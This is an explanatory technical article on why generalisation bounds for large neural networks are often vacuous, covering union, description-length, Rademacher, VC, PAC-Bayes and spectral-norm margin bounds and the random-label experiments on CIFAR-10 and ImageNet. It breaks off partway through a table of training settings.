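# Why generalisation bounds for neural networks are often vacuous, and what tighter guarantees require

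## What a generalisation bound says and when it is vacuous

A generalisation bound is an upper limit on the error that a trained predictor will make on new data. Researchers compute it from a finite set of examples, and it holds with a stated probability. Such bounds come from statistical learning theory, which studies when good performance on a sample carries over to the population it came from. The bounds are often useful for simple models. For large neural networks, which have millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights, the best-known bounds often permit an error rate above 100 per cent, even though the networks make few mistakes on new images or text.

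### Risk, and one predictor fixed in advance

A classifier h assigns one of several labels to an image. The theory assumes that labelled images come independently from a single unknown probability distribution, and that future images will too. In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) consider this a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature.

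The *population risk* R(h) is the classifier's expected loss on a fresh example from that distribution. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, R(h) is the true error rate. The *empirical risk* R̂(h) is the average loss on a sample of n examples, which with this loss can be computed by counting errors. Users care about R(h), but nobody can compute it because the distribution is unknown. The *generalisation gap* is R(h) − R̂(h), where R̂(h) is measured on the training set.

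Any sample may be unlucky, so a bound comes with a *confidence parameter* δ, the maximum allowed probability of drawing a sample for which the bound fails. With δ = 0.05, the bound would fail for at most one sample in twenty if the data collection were repeated many times. Here δ is a probability over samples, not the chance of an error on the next image.

Suppose first that somebody fixed h before seeing any of the n examples. Each example is then like a toss of a biased coin that comes up "wrong" with probability R(h), and the empirical risk is the observed share of wrong tosses. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent bounded quantities, limits the chance that this share falls far below the truth:

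Pr[ R(h) ≥ R̂(h) + t ] ≤ exp(−2nt²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for t gives the simplest generalisation bound. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

For 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the added margin is about 0.012, so an observed error of 5 per cent supports a limit of 6.2 per cent. Four times as many examples halve the margin. With 10,000 examples, lowering δ from 0.05 to one in a million raises the margin only to 0.026. The margin does not depend on the size of the predictor, so a network with a billion weights gets the same 0.012, provided that the 10,000 examples were not used to make or choose it.

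### Choosing the predictor with the same data

Training violates the condition that the predictor be fixed before seeing the data. If the labels of 20 examples are fair coin flips, every predictor has a true error of one half. A single predictor fixed in advance has about a one in a million chance of getting all 20 right. But if a million predictors guess independently, the chance that at least one gets all 20 right is about 61 per cent, and the true error of that predictor is still one half. Hoeffding's inequality holds for each of the million predictors individually, but it does not cover the one chosen for its score on the data.

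*Explaining generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan, 2021) describes the failure in terms of "bad" samples. Each predictor has a set of samples on which its empirical risk is misleading. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that this set has probability at most δ, but doesn't identify the samples in it. The bad sets may differ between predictors, so a learning method could in principle return, for every sample, a predictor for which that sample is bad.

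The repair is to make all the predictors behave at once. Call the set of predictors that the learning method could return the *hypothesis class*, and suppose it has M members. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is no larger than the sum of their probabilities, a fact known as the union bound. So the probability that any member of the class has a gap above t is at most M·exp(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ gives a margin that holds for every member simultaneously, and therefore for whichever one the data select:

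R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( (ln M + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

The term ln M accounts for choosing among M classifiers, and it is modest while M is modest. The University of Notre Dame lecture notes *Generalization* (2024) give the example of picking the best of 100 randomly initialised networks without training any of them. Alquier's *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) works out such a case: with 100 classifiers, 1,000 examples and a best observed error of 0.26, the limit on the true error is 0.322 at δ = 0.05. The margin for a single classifier fixed in advance would have been 0.039, so choosing among 100 adds 0.023.

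Nothing in this argument requires each predictor to receive an equal share of δ. Before seeing the data, assign each h a weight P(h), with the weights summing to at most 1, and allow h to fail with probability P(h)·δ. The failure probabilities still add up to at most δ. Solving exp(−2nt²) = P(h)·δ separately for each h yields

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

This weighted form also covers countably infinite classes. The larger a predictor's weight, the tighter its bound. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, stresses that the weights need not be true in any sense, and that the training method need not use them. Poorly chosen weights make the bound loose but not false. The only strict condition is that the weights are chosen before the data are seen.

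### A budget in bits

Weights of this kind can also be interpreted as code lengths. Before seeing the data, we can fix a code that describes every predictor by a string of bits, where no string is the beginning of another. If L(h) is the length of the string for h, the numbers 2^(−L(h)) sum to at most 1, so they can serve as the weights P(h). The term ln(1/P(h)) then equals L(h)·ln 2, so the bound grows with the predictor's *description length*. Wilson notes that in practice one can train a network by any method, measure the size of the stored file, and put that number into the formula. Converting an ordinary file into a code of the required kind adds a little length, about 21 bits for a file of 1,700 bits.

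A network with one million weights, each stored in 32 bits, gives a class of 2 to the power 32,000,000 predictors, so ln M is about 22.2 million. With 60,000 training examples, 2n is 120,000. Dividing ln M by 2n gives about 185, and the square root is 13.6. Even if the network makes no training errors, the upper bound on its error rate is 13.6, which is vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

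Run backwards, the same formula gives the longest description that a desired gap allows, again with 60,000 examples and δ = 0.05:

| Largest gap allowed | Bits of description | Equivalent in 32-bit weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 430 | 13 |
| 0.1 | 1,700 | 54 |
| 0.2 | 6,900 | 216 |
| 0.5 | 43,000 | 1,350 |
| 1.0 | 173,000 | 5,410 |

The bound guarantees a gap of at most 0.1 only if the trained network can be described in about 1,700 bits or fewer, but the network as stored takes 32 million. The bound tightens slowly as data are added, so guaranteeing the same gap with all 32 million bits would take about 1.1 billion examples. The alternative is a much shorter description of the trained network.

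A bound is *vacuous* when the error it guarantees is no better than that of random guessing, or when it exceeds the largest possible loss. With ten equally common classes, guessing gives an error of 0.9, so a bound of 0.95 is vacuous even though it is below 1. Alquier's tutorial considers a two-class network with 1,000,100 weights, each either −1 or +1, and 10,000 training images. The formula gives a bound of about 5.9 (the tutorial prints 13.58, an arithmetic slip). With a million images the bound is 0.59, which is a possible error rate but still worse than tossing a coin.

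A vacuous bound is true, but it is not evidence that the network performs badly. The classical guarantees hold even for the worst possible distribution, as Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, so a class without such a guarantee may still do well on the distributions that occur in practice. They also use "vacuous" more broadly. If a fraction q of labels is pure noise, a predictor that fits its training data perfectly has a generalisation gap of at least q, however much data there is, and they conclude that bounds on the gap must be vacuous. That does not follow in the numerical sense of the word. With 10 per cent noise, a bound of 15 per cent on the error would be informative, although it would never shrink to zero.

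### Classes too large to count

When a network's weights are treated as real numbers, the class is too large to list, so a bound cannot rely on counting its members. The aim is still to show *uniform convergence*, which means that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, the empirical and population risks are close for every member of the class at once. Other methods establish this by measuring how flexibly the class can fit data.

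The *Rademacher complexity* of a class F on a sample z₁, …, zₙ uses random signs σ₁, …, σₙ, each +1 or −1 with equal probability:

Rad(F) = E_σ [ sup over f in F of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(zᵢ) ]

Here E_σ is the average over the random signs, and "sup", the supremum, is the highest value that any member of the class attains or approaches. The quantity measures how well the best-matching function correlates with pure noise. For losses between 0 and 1, let F contain, for each predictor h, the function that maps an example to h's loss on it. The general theorem is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every h in the class satisfies

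R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + 2·Rad(F) + 3·√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

The supremum in the Rademacher complexity accounts for the whole effect of choosing a function from the class. For one fixed function, the random signs cancel on average, so the complexity is zero and the remaining margin is of the same kind as Hoeffding's. Because the supremum is inside the average, it may be taken at a different function for each pattern of signs, including functions that training would never return.

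The complexity does not have to grow with the number of weights. For linear predictors with a weight vector of length at most B and inputs of length at most C, the lecture notes *Generalization* derive a complexity of at most BC/√n, whatever the number of dimensions. But if a two-class model can produce every possible labelling of its sample, its predictions, written as ±1, have complexity 1. The corresponding class of losses has complexity 1/2, so the term 2·Rad(F) alone equals 1. Standard image networks come close to this case, since they can fit random labels almost perfectly.

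An older measure, the *VC dimension*, is the size d of the largest set of points to which the class can assign all 2^d possible two-class labellings. It gives a bound on the gap of order √(d·ln n / n). Nagarajan notes that for networks d is roughly as large as the number of weights, so the bound is vacuous once weights outnumber examples. But in general the number of parameters is an unreliable guide to VC dimension. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite the family of sine curves sin(αx), which has a single parameter and infinite VC dimension.

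One way to get a tighter bound is to apply uniform convergence to a smaller class. If a training method nearly always returns predictors from a restricted subset, for instance networks with small weights, a bound for that subset is enough. It is hard to identify a subset that is small enough and to prove a useful bound for it.

### Distributions in place of single predictors

PAC-Bayes theory extends the weighted union bound to continuous classes. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) It uses two probability distributions over predictors: a *prior* P, fixed before the bound's data are seen, and a *posterior* Q, which may depend on those data in any way. The guarantee concerns a *stochastic predictor*, one that draws its weights afresh from Q for every input. In square-root form, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every Q at once,

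E_Q[R(h)] ≤ E_Q[R̂(h)] + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) )

where E_Q is the average over predictors drawn from Q. The *KL divergence* KL(Q‖P) is the average under Q of ln(Q(h)/P(h)). It is zero when Q equals P and grows as the posterior concentrates where the prior put little probability. A tighter version of the bound, which matters most when the training error is near zero, replaces the square root by an inverted divergence between error rates.

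Alquier gives a short proof of a close relative of this bound. Hoeffding's inequality has an exponential form: for a fixed h and any number λ > 0, the average of exp(λ(R(h) − R̂(h))) over samples is at most exp(λ²/(8n)). Averaging over the prior preserves this, because the prior does not depend on the sample. A classical identity then converts the average under P into a statement about every Q simultaneously, at the cost of the KL divergence. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a positive quantity can greatly exceed its mean, turns the result into a bound with confidence δ:

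E_Q[R(h)] ≤ E_Q[R̂(h)] + λ/(8n) + (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/λ

The best λ would turn the last two terms into the square root of (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/(2n). But that λ depends on Q, and therefore on the data, while the proof requires a λ fixed in advance. Avoiding this tuning adds a logarithmic term to the bound, such as the ln(2√n) in the square-root form.

If the class is countable and Q puts all its probability on a single predictor h, the KL divergence is ln(1/P(h)) and the averages over Q are the risks of h. The result is the weighted union bound with an extra ln(2√n) term. For 60,000 examples, that term is about 9 bits, a small part of the 1,700-bit budget.

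Spreading the posterior over many predictors can reduce the KL divergence far more. If 1,024 predictors have equal prior weight and fit the data equally well, a posterior spread evenly over them has a KL divergence ln 1,024, or ten bits, smaller than a posterior on just one. A network whose weights tolerate large random changes has an enormous number of such near-equivalents. The bound then applies to the randomised predictor, which is not quite the network that an engineer would deploy. When the prior is continuous, a posterior on a single network can't replace the spread-out one, because the KL divergence would be infinite. Wilson answers that real networks store their weights at finite precision, so the discrete version of the bound applies to them directly.

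### Certifying a model and explaining why training works

Readers often confuse two purposes that a bound can serve. One is to certify a particular model by putting a trustworthy number on its error. The plain Hoeffding bound on held-out data, meaning labelled examples not used to train or choose the predictor, is hard to beat for this purpose. It gives the margin of 0.012 from 10,000 examples, for a network of any size. However, it uses labels that might otherwise have improved the training, and it gives little guidance on what to do next. Alquier observes that we cannot tell from a certified error of at most 0.12 whether more data would lower the figure or whether no predictor in the class does better.

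The other purpose is to explain why training on a finite sample produced a predictor that works elsewhere. The held-out bound is useless for this because it only restates that the network did well on unseen data. Nagarajan proposes that an explanation should use no more information than the learning method had, which restricts it to the training set and whatever was known beforehand. A certificate has to be small, but in his view a huge bound may still be instructive as an explanation if it rises and falls with the true gap as the amount of data, network size or label noise changes.

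Researchers disagree about whether bounds based on description length explain generalisation. Wilson argues that they do, and that a large network generalises because it both fits the data and compresses well. Counting bits gives this view some support. A predictor needs about 199,000 bits to reproduce 60,000 random labels from ten classes, and the bound reaches 1 at 173,000. The bound is therefore vacuous for a predictor that memorises such labels, but it can be informative for one that fits compressible structure. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that no theorem connects the simplicity of an individual model with generalisation. The weighted union bound is such a theorem for any code fixed in advance, so the objection fails if taken literally. Their stronger point is that a description is short only relative to a code, and the learning problem does not determine which code to use.

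Wilson replies that translating between programming languages adds at most kilobytes, which is negligible beside terabytes of data. With 60,000 examples, however, a single extra kilobyte is more than 8,000 bits, enough by itself to permit a gap of 0.22. On small data sets, then, the bound depends heavily on the choice of code, and an explanation of generalisation has to justify that choice. On any data set, it also has to explain why training finds a compressible network, which the bound takes as given.

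## Image classifiers that fit random labels

By the mid-2010s the most accurate image classifiers had more weights than training examples, so bounds based on network size were vacuous for them. According to the retrospective essay *the paper that killed deep learning theory*, theorists still hoped to show that the networks produced by ordinary training form a much simpler class. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this idea in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* by training standard networks on a normal data set and then on a copy with random labels, and found that the networks fitted both.

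### The experiment

The main data set was CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small colour images for training and 10,000 for testing, in ten classes. Zhang and colleagues trained reduced versions of Inception and AlexNet, which are convolutional networks and so apply the same small filters across the whole image. They also trained multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which connect every unit in a layer to every unit in the next. Finally, they trained a full-size Inception network on ImageNet, with 1,281,167 photographs in 1,000 classes.

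The researchers trained the networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on a few examples at a time. They used the same learning rates and other settings for the random labels as for the true ones. They drew the random labels once and kept them fixed throughout training.

| Network on CIFAR-10 | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels (%) | Training accuracy, random labels (%) | Test accuracy, random labels (%) |
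|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75–89.31 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07–81.22 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| MLP, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39–53.35 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.39–50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

The ranges come from switching weight decay and random cropping on and off. With true labels, every network reached at least 99.8 per cent training accuracy. Guessing gives 10 per cent accuracy on test images, and no method can do better after training on random labels. On ImageNet, Inception fitted 95.20 per cent of more than a million random labels without retuning, and its test accuracy was 0.11 per cent. Fitting random labels took longer than fitting true ones by only a small constant factor.

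In other runs, Zhang and colleagues corrupted the images instead of the labels. They shuffled the pixels of all images in the same random way, shuffled each image's pixels in a different random way, or replaced the pixels with Gaussian noise. The networks still reached zero training error.

In another series of experiments, each label was replaced with a random class with probability p. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every value of p, but test error rose steadily towards 90 per cent as p increased. At intermediate values, a network can therefore memorise the wrong labels and still learn much of the real pattern.

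### From random labels to a vacuous bound

If a two-class network with outputs of ±1 perfectly fits random labels σᵢ, each product σᵢh(xᵢ) in the definition of Rademacher complexity equals 1, so their average is also 1, the largest possible value.

Rademacher complexity averages the best score over all patterns of signs, but an experiment uses only one. Flipping one sign changes the best score by at most 2/n, so the score for a single random pattern is almost always close to the average. With 50,000 images, one perfect fit puts the complexity above 0.98 with 95 per cent confidence.

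CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so the bound uses the Rademacher complexity of the losses. Suppose each image gets a wrong label with probability one half. This is the partial-corruption experiment with p = 5/9, because a randomly drawn class is correct one time in ten. Let σᵢ be +1 where the label is wrong and −1 where it is right. A network that fits these labels has loss 1 against the true labels wherever σᵢ = +1 and loss 0 elsewhere. The average of σᵢ times the loss is therefore the share of wrong labels, about one half. This is the maximum complexity for losses between 0 and 1, so the term 2·Rad(F) in the general theorem is about 1, and the bound is vacuous even for a network with no training errors.

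Replacing Rademacher complexity with another measure of the class does not help. Let B be any bound on the generalisation gap that depends only on the class, the number of examples and δ, and that holds for every distribution. Inception trained on random labels has a gap of about 0.90, and practically every draw of random labels would give a similar gap, so B must be at least about 0.90. B is the same for Inception trained on the true labels, because the class and the number of examples are the same, but that network's measured gap without regularisers is 0.14. The same problem remains if B also depends on the images but not on the labels, because both networks were trained on the same images.

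Restricting the class to the networks that training can reach is not enough either. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski et al., 2017) defines the *effective capacity* of a training method as the set of predictors it can return on some data set. This set includes the networks that fit random labels, since ordinary SGD produced them.

A bound for the whole class must cover networks that generalise poorly, even if it is valid only for the distribution with true labels. *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (2019) produced networks that fitted the true training labels but generalised poorly, by training them first on random labels and then on true ones. One network prepared in this way for *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021) had zero training loss and a test accuracy of 48 per cent, so any bound on the gap between training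 and test error that covers it must be at least about 0.52. A tighter bound has to exclude such networks, for instance by taking the random starting point of normal training into account.

### A network with 2n + d weights that fits any labels

Zhang and colleagues also proved that quite small networks can memorise. Their theorem concerns a two-layer network of ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. With 2n + d weights, such a network can assign any chosen numbers to n distinct points in d dimensions. It computes

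c(z) = Σⱼ wⱼ · max(⟨a, z⟩ − bⱼ, 0)

where a contains d weights and there are n thresholds bⱼ and n output weights wⱼ. The construction has three steps:

1. Choose a direction a along which all n points have different positions xᵢ = ⟨a, zᵢ⟩, and number the points in increasing order of position.
2. Place the thresholds between the points, so that b₁ < x₁ < b₂ < x₂ < … < bₙ < xₙ. The first point then activates only the first unit, the second point activates the first two, and so on.
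3. Choose w₁ to give the first point its label. Then choose w₂ to correct the output at the second point, which leaves the first unaffected, and continue to the last point.

For example, take points at positions 1, 2 and 3, thresholds at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and labels 1, 0 and 1. The first point requires 0.5w₁ = 1, so w₁ = 2. The second requires 1.5·2 + 0.5w₂ = 0, so w₂ = −6. The third requires 2.5·2 − 1.5·6 + 0.5w₃ = 1, so w₃ = 10. The coefficient matrix is triangular with a non-zero diagonal, so the equations always have a solution.

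For the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, cropped to 28 by 28 pixels with three colour channels, the construction needs 102,352 weights. The small Inception network has 16 times as many. The theorem shows only that suitable weights exist for this two-layer network, and the evidence that SGD finds memorising weights in standard architectures comes from experiments.

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021) later proved, in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, that a network can memorise n points with far fewer weights, about √n up to logarithmic factors, if the points are not too close together and their dimension is not too large. But each weight needs about √n bits of precision, so together they hold on the order of n bits. A low weight count therefore does not give a memorising network a small description-length bound.

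### VC dimension of networks for handwritten digits

*Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) proves that the VC dimension of ReLU networks with W weights and L layers is at most of order W·L·log W. It also constructs networks whose VC dimension is of order W·L·log(W/L), so the upper bound can't be much lower in general.

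*Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) used a formula of this type for networks trained on MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits. The networks had between 326,000 and 2.4 million weights, and the upper bounds on their VC dimension ranged from 26 million to 187 million. With n = 55,000 training examples, and ignoring constant factors, the classical bound's expression √(VC dimension · ln n / n) is about 72 for the smallest of these VC-dimension bounds and 193 for the largest.

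These figures are upper limits, so the true VC dimensions could be lower, but Dziugaite and Roy note that a network's VC dimension is typically at least its number of weights. Replacing 26 million with the weight count of 326,000 still gives a bound of about 8. By the same reasoning, a first layer of 72 fully connected units is enough to make the bound vacuous on MNIST, because each unit has one weight for each of the 784 pixels, giving 56,448 weights in total.

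A large VC dimension means that networks can fit every labelling of *some* large set of points, but arbitrary labels might have been harder to fit on natural photographs. Zhang and colleagues showed experimentally that networks can fit random labels on actual photographs.

### Stability of the training method

Another approach is to study the training method instead of the class. A method has *uniform stability* β if replacing one example in any training set changes the loss on any example by at most β. The average generalisation gap is then at most β, because a training example that has been replaced is new to the resulting network, and the loss on it has changed by at most β.

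After training on random labels, Inception has zero loss on each training image. If one image had been left out of the training set, the network would have predicted its random label correctly only one time in ten, for an average loss of 0.9. So β is at least 0.9. Because β is defined over every possible training set, the same value applies when the labels are true, and the resulting bound is again vacuous.

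Hardt, Recht and Singer had earlier proved a stability bound for SGD, but for networks it allowed only a few passes over the data. Zhang and colleagues argue that their experiment explains this limit. Weaker forms of stability depend on the data distribution, so they can differ between true and random labels. The weakest form is equivalent to bounding the generalisation gap itself and has proved difficult to use.

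### Weight decay, dropout and augmentation

Engineers often train with *regularisers*, techniques meant to discourage overfitting. Weight decay penalises large weights, dropout randomly switches off units during training, and data augmentation adds altered copies of the images. If these techniques prevented memorisation, a bound could use the smaller class of functions that the network could still learn.

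Regularisers at their usual strengths mostly did not prevent networks from fitting random labels. On ImageNet, Inception fitted 91.18 per cent of the random labels with dropout and weight decay, and 87.81 per cent with weight decay alone. On CIFAR-10 with weight decay, Inception and the larger MLP fitted all the random labels, the smaller MLP fitted 99.21 per cent, and AlexNet failed to converge. Inception also fitted more than 99 per cent with augmented images, although this required longer training and a changed decay setting.

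With true labels, the networks generalised without any of these techniques. Inception's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 85.75 per cent without regularisers and 89.05 per cent with weight decay and random cropping. Zhang and colleagues conclude that explicit regularisation is neither necessary nor sufficient for generalisation. This is fair if "generalisation" means doing much better than chance, but regularisation had a large effect on ImageNet, where removing all three techniques reduced test accuracy from 77.84 to 59.80 per cent. Accuracy was 72.95 per cent with augmentation alone.

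The results also depend on the strength of the regulariser. Arpit and colleagues found that suitably tuned dropout makes it harder for networks to fit noise without harming generalisation on real data. So the experiment does not show that every practical form of regularisation leaves the function class too large for a useful bound.

### Bounds that can still work

The argument against B fails if the bound can take different values for the two trained networks. It can do so by depending on the size or description length of the trained weights, by using the labels, or by covering only the networks that a particular training method returns on the actual data.

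Evidence suggests that networks trained on real data differ in relevant ways from those trained on noise. Arpit and colleagues trained networks from 100 random starting points for a single pass over the data. With real data, many examples were consistently classified correctly or consistently misclassified, which suggests that some fit simple patterns and others do not. With noise, the examples differed much less in difficulty. Networks trained on noise also had more test images close to a decision boundary, where a small change to the image alters the predicted class.

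Zhang, Bengio and colleagues republished their paper in 2021 as *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, which proposed the experiment as a test for any measure of generalisation. A measure that has the same value for natural and randomised data cannot be a good one. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (Valle-Pérez and Louis, 2020) similarly requires a bound to predict a higher error when labels are corrupted. This is a minimum requirement, since a bound of 1.2 for true labels and 1.5 for random ones would meet it and still be vacuous for both.

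Wilson points out that PAC-Bayes and description-length bounds, which predate the experiment, pass the test. A network that memorises random labels needs too long a description for an informative bound, but one that fits true labels may have a much shorter description. The PAC-Bayes bound of Dziugaite and Roy also becomes vacuous when they randomise the labels. Wilson concludes that understanding deep learning never required rethinking generalisation. His case is strong against the claim in the 2016 paper's title, but the paper's argument against bounds on the whole class still holds, and he accepts it for Rademacher complexity and VC dimension.

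Models other than neural networks can also memorise their training labels and still generalise. Wilson repeats the partial-corruption experiment with a Gaussian process, a much older kind of statistical model. The Gaussian process fits the corrupted CIFAR-10 labels exactly, and its test accuracy declines gradually as the corruption increases.

Zhang and colleagues suggested that SGD may tend to find solutions that generalise. For a linear model started at zero, each step adds a multiple of a training input to the weights, so if SGD reaches a perfect fit, it finds the one with the smallest weight norm (the length of the weight vector). But the norm alone did not predict the error. On MNIST, a preprocessing step raised the norm from about 220 to 390 while the test error fell from 1.2 to 0.6 per cent. This comparison is not decisive, because preprocessing also changed the inputs, and the Rademacher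 bound for linear predictors depends on the product of the weight norm and the input norm.

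## Weight-norm and margin bounds measured on trained networks

After the random-label experiment, theorists developed bounds that depend on the size of a network's trained weights instead of their number, as the bound for linear predictors does.

These bounds are also tighter when margins are large. The *margin* of a labelled example is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. Let R̂_γ(h) be the share of training examples with a margin of at most γ. It is never below the training error, because it also counts correctly classified examples whose margins are at most γ. Using R̂_γ(h) instead of the training error means that the bound's proof has to approximate the network's scores only to within about γ.

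A raw margin is meaningful only relative to the size of the weights, because doubling the last layer's weights doubles every margin without changing any predicted label. As Nagarajan points out, a bound that shrank as the raw margin grew would therefore be invalid, since rescaling the weights could make it arbitrarily small.

### How a product of spectral norms arises

The *spectral norm* ‖W‖ of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. A ReLU never increases the distance between two vectors, so a layer increases it by at most a factor of ‖W‖. Across L layers, distances grow by at most a factor of ‖W₁‖·‖W₂‖·…·‖W_L‖. This product is an upper bound on the network's *Lipschitz constant*, the largest ratio of the change in output to the change in input.

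A similar argument bounds the effect of changing the weights. Suppose that inputs have length at most C and that we add a small matrix Uᵢ to the weights of layer i.

1. The vector entering layer i has length at most C times the product of the earlier spectral norms.
2. The added matrix changes the layer's output by at most ‖Uᵢ‖ times that length.
3. The later layers magnify this change by at most the product of their own spectral norms.

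The final scores therefore change by at most C·Π‖Wⱼ‖·‖Uᵢ‖/‖Wᵢ‖, where Π is the product over all layers. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, prove that when all layers change at once, the scores change by at most e (about 2.72) times the sum of these terms, provided that each ‖Uᵢ‖ is at most ‖Wᵢ‖/L.

They then apply PAC-Bayes. The prior is a Gaussian centred on zero, and the posterior is a Gaussian with the same standard deviation σ, centred on the trained weights w. The KL divergence is |w|²/(2σ²), so more noise gives a tighter bound. But the noise must be small enough to change each score by less than γ/4 with probability at least one half. Examples with margins above γ then keep their correct labels, which lets the guarantee pass from the stochastic predictor to the trained network itself. In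 a layer of H units, the noise matrix has a spectral norm of order σ√H, so wider layers tolerate less noise per weight. Without constants and logarithms, the result is

R(h) ≤ R̂_γ(h) + [C·L·√H / (γ√n)] · Π‖Wᵢ‖ · √( Σ ‖Wᵢ‖_F² / ‖Wᵢ‖² )

The Frobenius norm ‖W‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. C/γ is the ratio of the inputs' length to the margin, and L√H comes from adding noise to L layers of H units. The product limits how much the network can magnify a change. The ratio ‖Wᵢ‖_F/‖Wᵢ‖ is 1 for a matrix that responds to only one direction and √H for one that stretches all directions equally.

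A month earlier, Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, had reached a similar bound by counting. They construct a finite set of networks such that every network in the class has nearly the same scores on the training inputs as some member of the set. The logarithm of the size of this set then plays the part of ln M. The construction goes layer by layer, and later layers magnify each approximation error, so the same product appears:

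R(h) ≤ R̂_γ(h) + [C / (γ√n)] · Π‖Wᵢ‖ · ( Σ (‖Wᵢ − Mᵢ‖₂,₁ / ‖Wᵢ‖)^(2/3) )^(3/2)

Here ‖·‖₂,₁ is the sum of the lengths of the incoming weight vectors of a layer's units. The reference matrices Mᵢ can be anything fixed in advance, such as zero or the random starting weights. The bound has no explicit factor of the width H, but the (2,1) norm can be √H times the Frobenius norm. Bartlett and colleagues show that, up to logarithms, their bound is never the worse of the two bounds.

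### A worked evaluation

Consider five layers of 1,024 units, a margin of 10 and 60,000 training examples. Let the inputs have length 10, which is typical of MNIST images with pixel values between 0 and 1. Measure the weights from their random start, and suppose that training has moved each matrix by a Frobenius distance equal to the layer's spectral norm. The sum under the square root is then 5. If the movement is spread evenly over the units, the two bounds agree. With constants and logarithms dropped, they give these limits on the gap:

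| Spectral norm of each layer | Product over five layers | Limit on the gap | Examples needed for a limit of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 128,000 |
| 1.5 | 7.6 | 11 | 7.4 million |
| 2 | 32 | 47 | 131 million |
| 2.83 | 181 | 264 | 4.2 billion |

The product of spectral norms is the main reason the bound is so large. A standard random initialisation for ReLU networks gives a square layer a spectral norm of about 2.83, so the product is 181 before training begins. The product cannot fall much below 1, because at 1 an input of length 10 already gives scores too small for margins much above 10. Even with a product of 1 the bound is vacuous, because the factor L√H = 160 cancels most of the division by √n = 245.

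The older VC-dimension bound is roughly LH/√n on the same terms, or 21 for this network. The norm-based bounds are worse than that once each layer's spectral norm exceeds about 1.7.

### Three sources of slack

Multiplying the spectral norms assumes that every layer receives the input it stretches most. With standard random initialisation, a layer and its ReLU units keep a typical vector at about the same length, while the bound allows it to grow by a factor of 2.83 at each layer. A better proof for the same class of networks would not remove this slack, because Bartlett and colleagues prove that the Rademacher complexity of the class whose spectral norms multiply to at most r is at least proportional to r. They leave open whether an average measured on the data could replace the worst-case Lipschitz constant.

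Depth makes the problem worse because the bound multiplies the layers' spectral norms, so any excess over 1 compounds. Earlier bounds multiplied Frobenius norms instead, and that product would be far larger, about 190 million at the random start in the example. The product of spectral norms at least avoids exponential growth with depth if every layer's norm stays close to 1.

The dependence on width comes partly from adding equally strong noise to every weight, as Neyshabur and colleagues do, though a network may tolerate much more noise in some weights than in others. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (Yi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) lets the noise vary with the sensitivity of the outputs to each weight, and chooses it to minimise the KL divergence. The resulting bounds are comparable to or tighter than the earlier ones for fully connected, residual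 and convolutional networks.

### Margins on true and random labels

To test whether their bound tracks the true error, Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with true and with random labels. The raw margins looked similar, but once divided by the weight-norm factor from the bound, they were clearly smaller for random labels than for true ones. Normalised margins were much larger on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, consistent with MNIST being easier. During training, the weights kept growing while the normalised margins and the generalisation gap stabilised.

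These bounds therefore pass the test that VC dimension and the Rademacher complexity of the whole class failed. However, the experiment compared data sets of different difficulty, not different amounts of the same kind of data.

### Bounds that grow with the training set

In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) measured that effect. They trained fully connected networks of depth 5 and width 1,024 on MNIST subsets of different sizes, using SGD with a batch size of 1. To make the runs comparable, they stopped each one when 99 per cent of the training examples had a margin of at least 10.

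Test error fell as n^(−0.43), where n is the number of training examples. The product of spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to n, and the distance of the weights from their random start grew at least as n^0.4. Both spectral bounds grew at least as n^0.68, because their numerators rose faster than the √n in the denominator. Ten times as much data would cut the test error to 37 per cent of its former value but raise the bounds almost fivefold. The VC-dimension bound is large, but it shrinks as data are added.

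Nagarajan and Kolter tried several ways of improving the bounds. When they set γ to the median margin, which counts half the training examples as errors, the bounds still grew as n^0.48. Centring the class on a point other than the random start would not help much either, because networks trained from the same start on two separate samples lay far apart, and the distance between them also grew with n. The networks on the straight line between them had the same test error as the two at its ends, so distance between weights is evidently a poor guide to how differently these networks classify.

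The growth depends strongly on the training settings:

| Setting | Change in the bounds | Change in test error |
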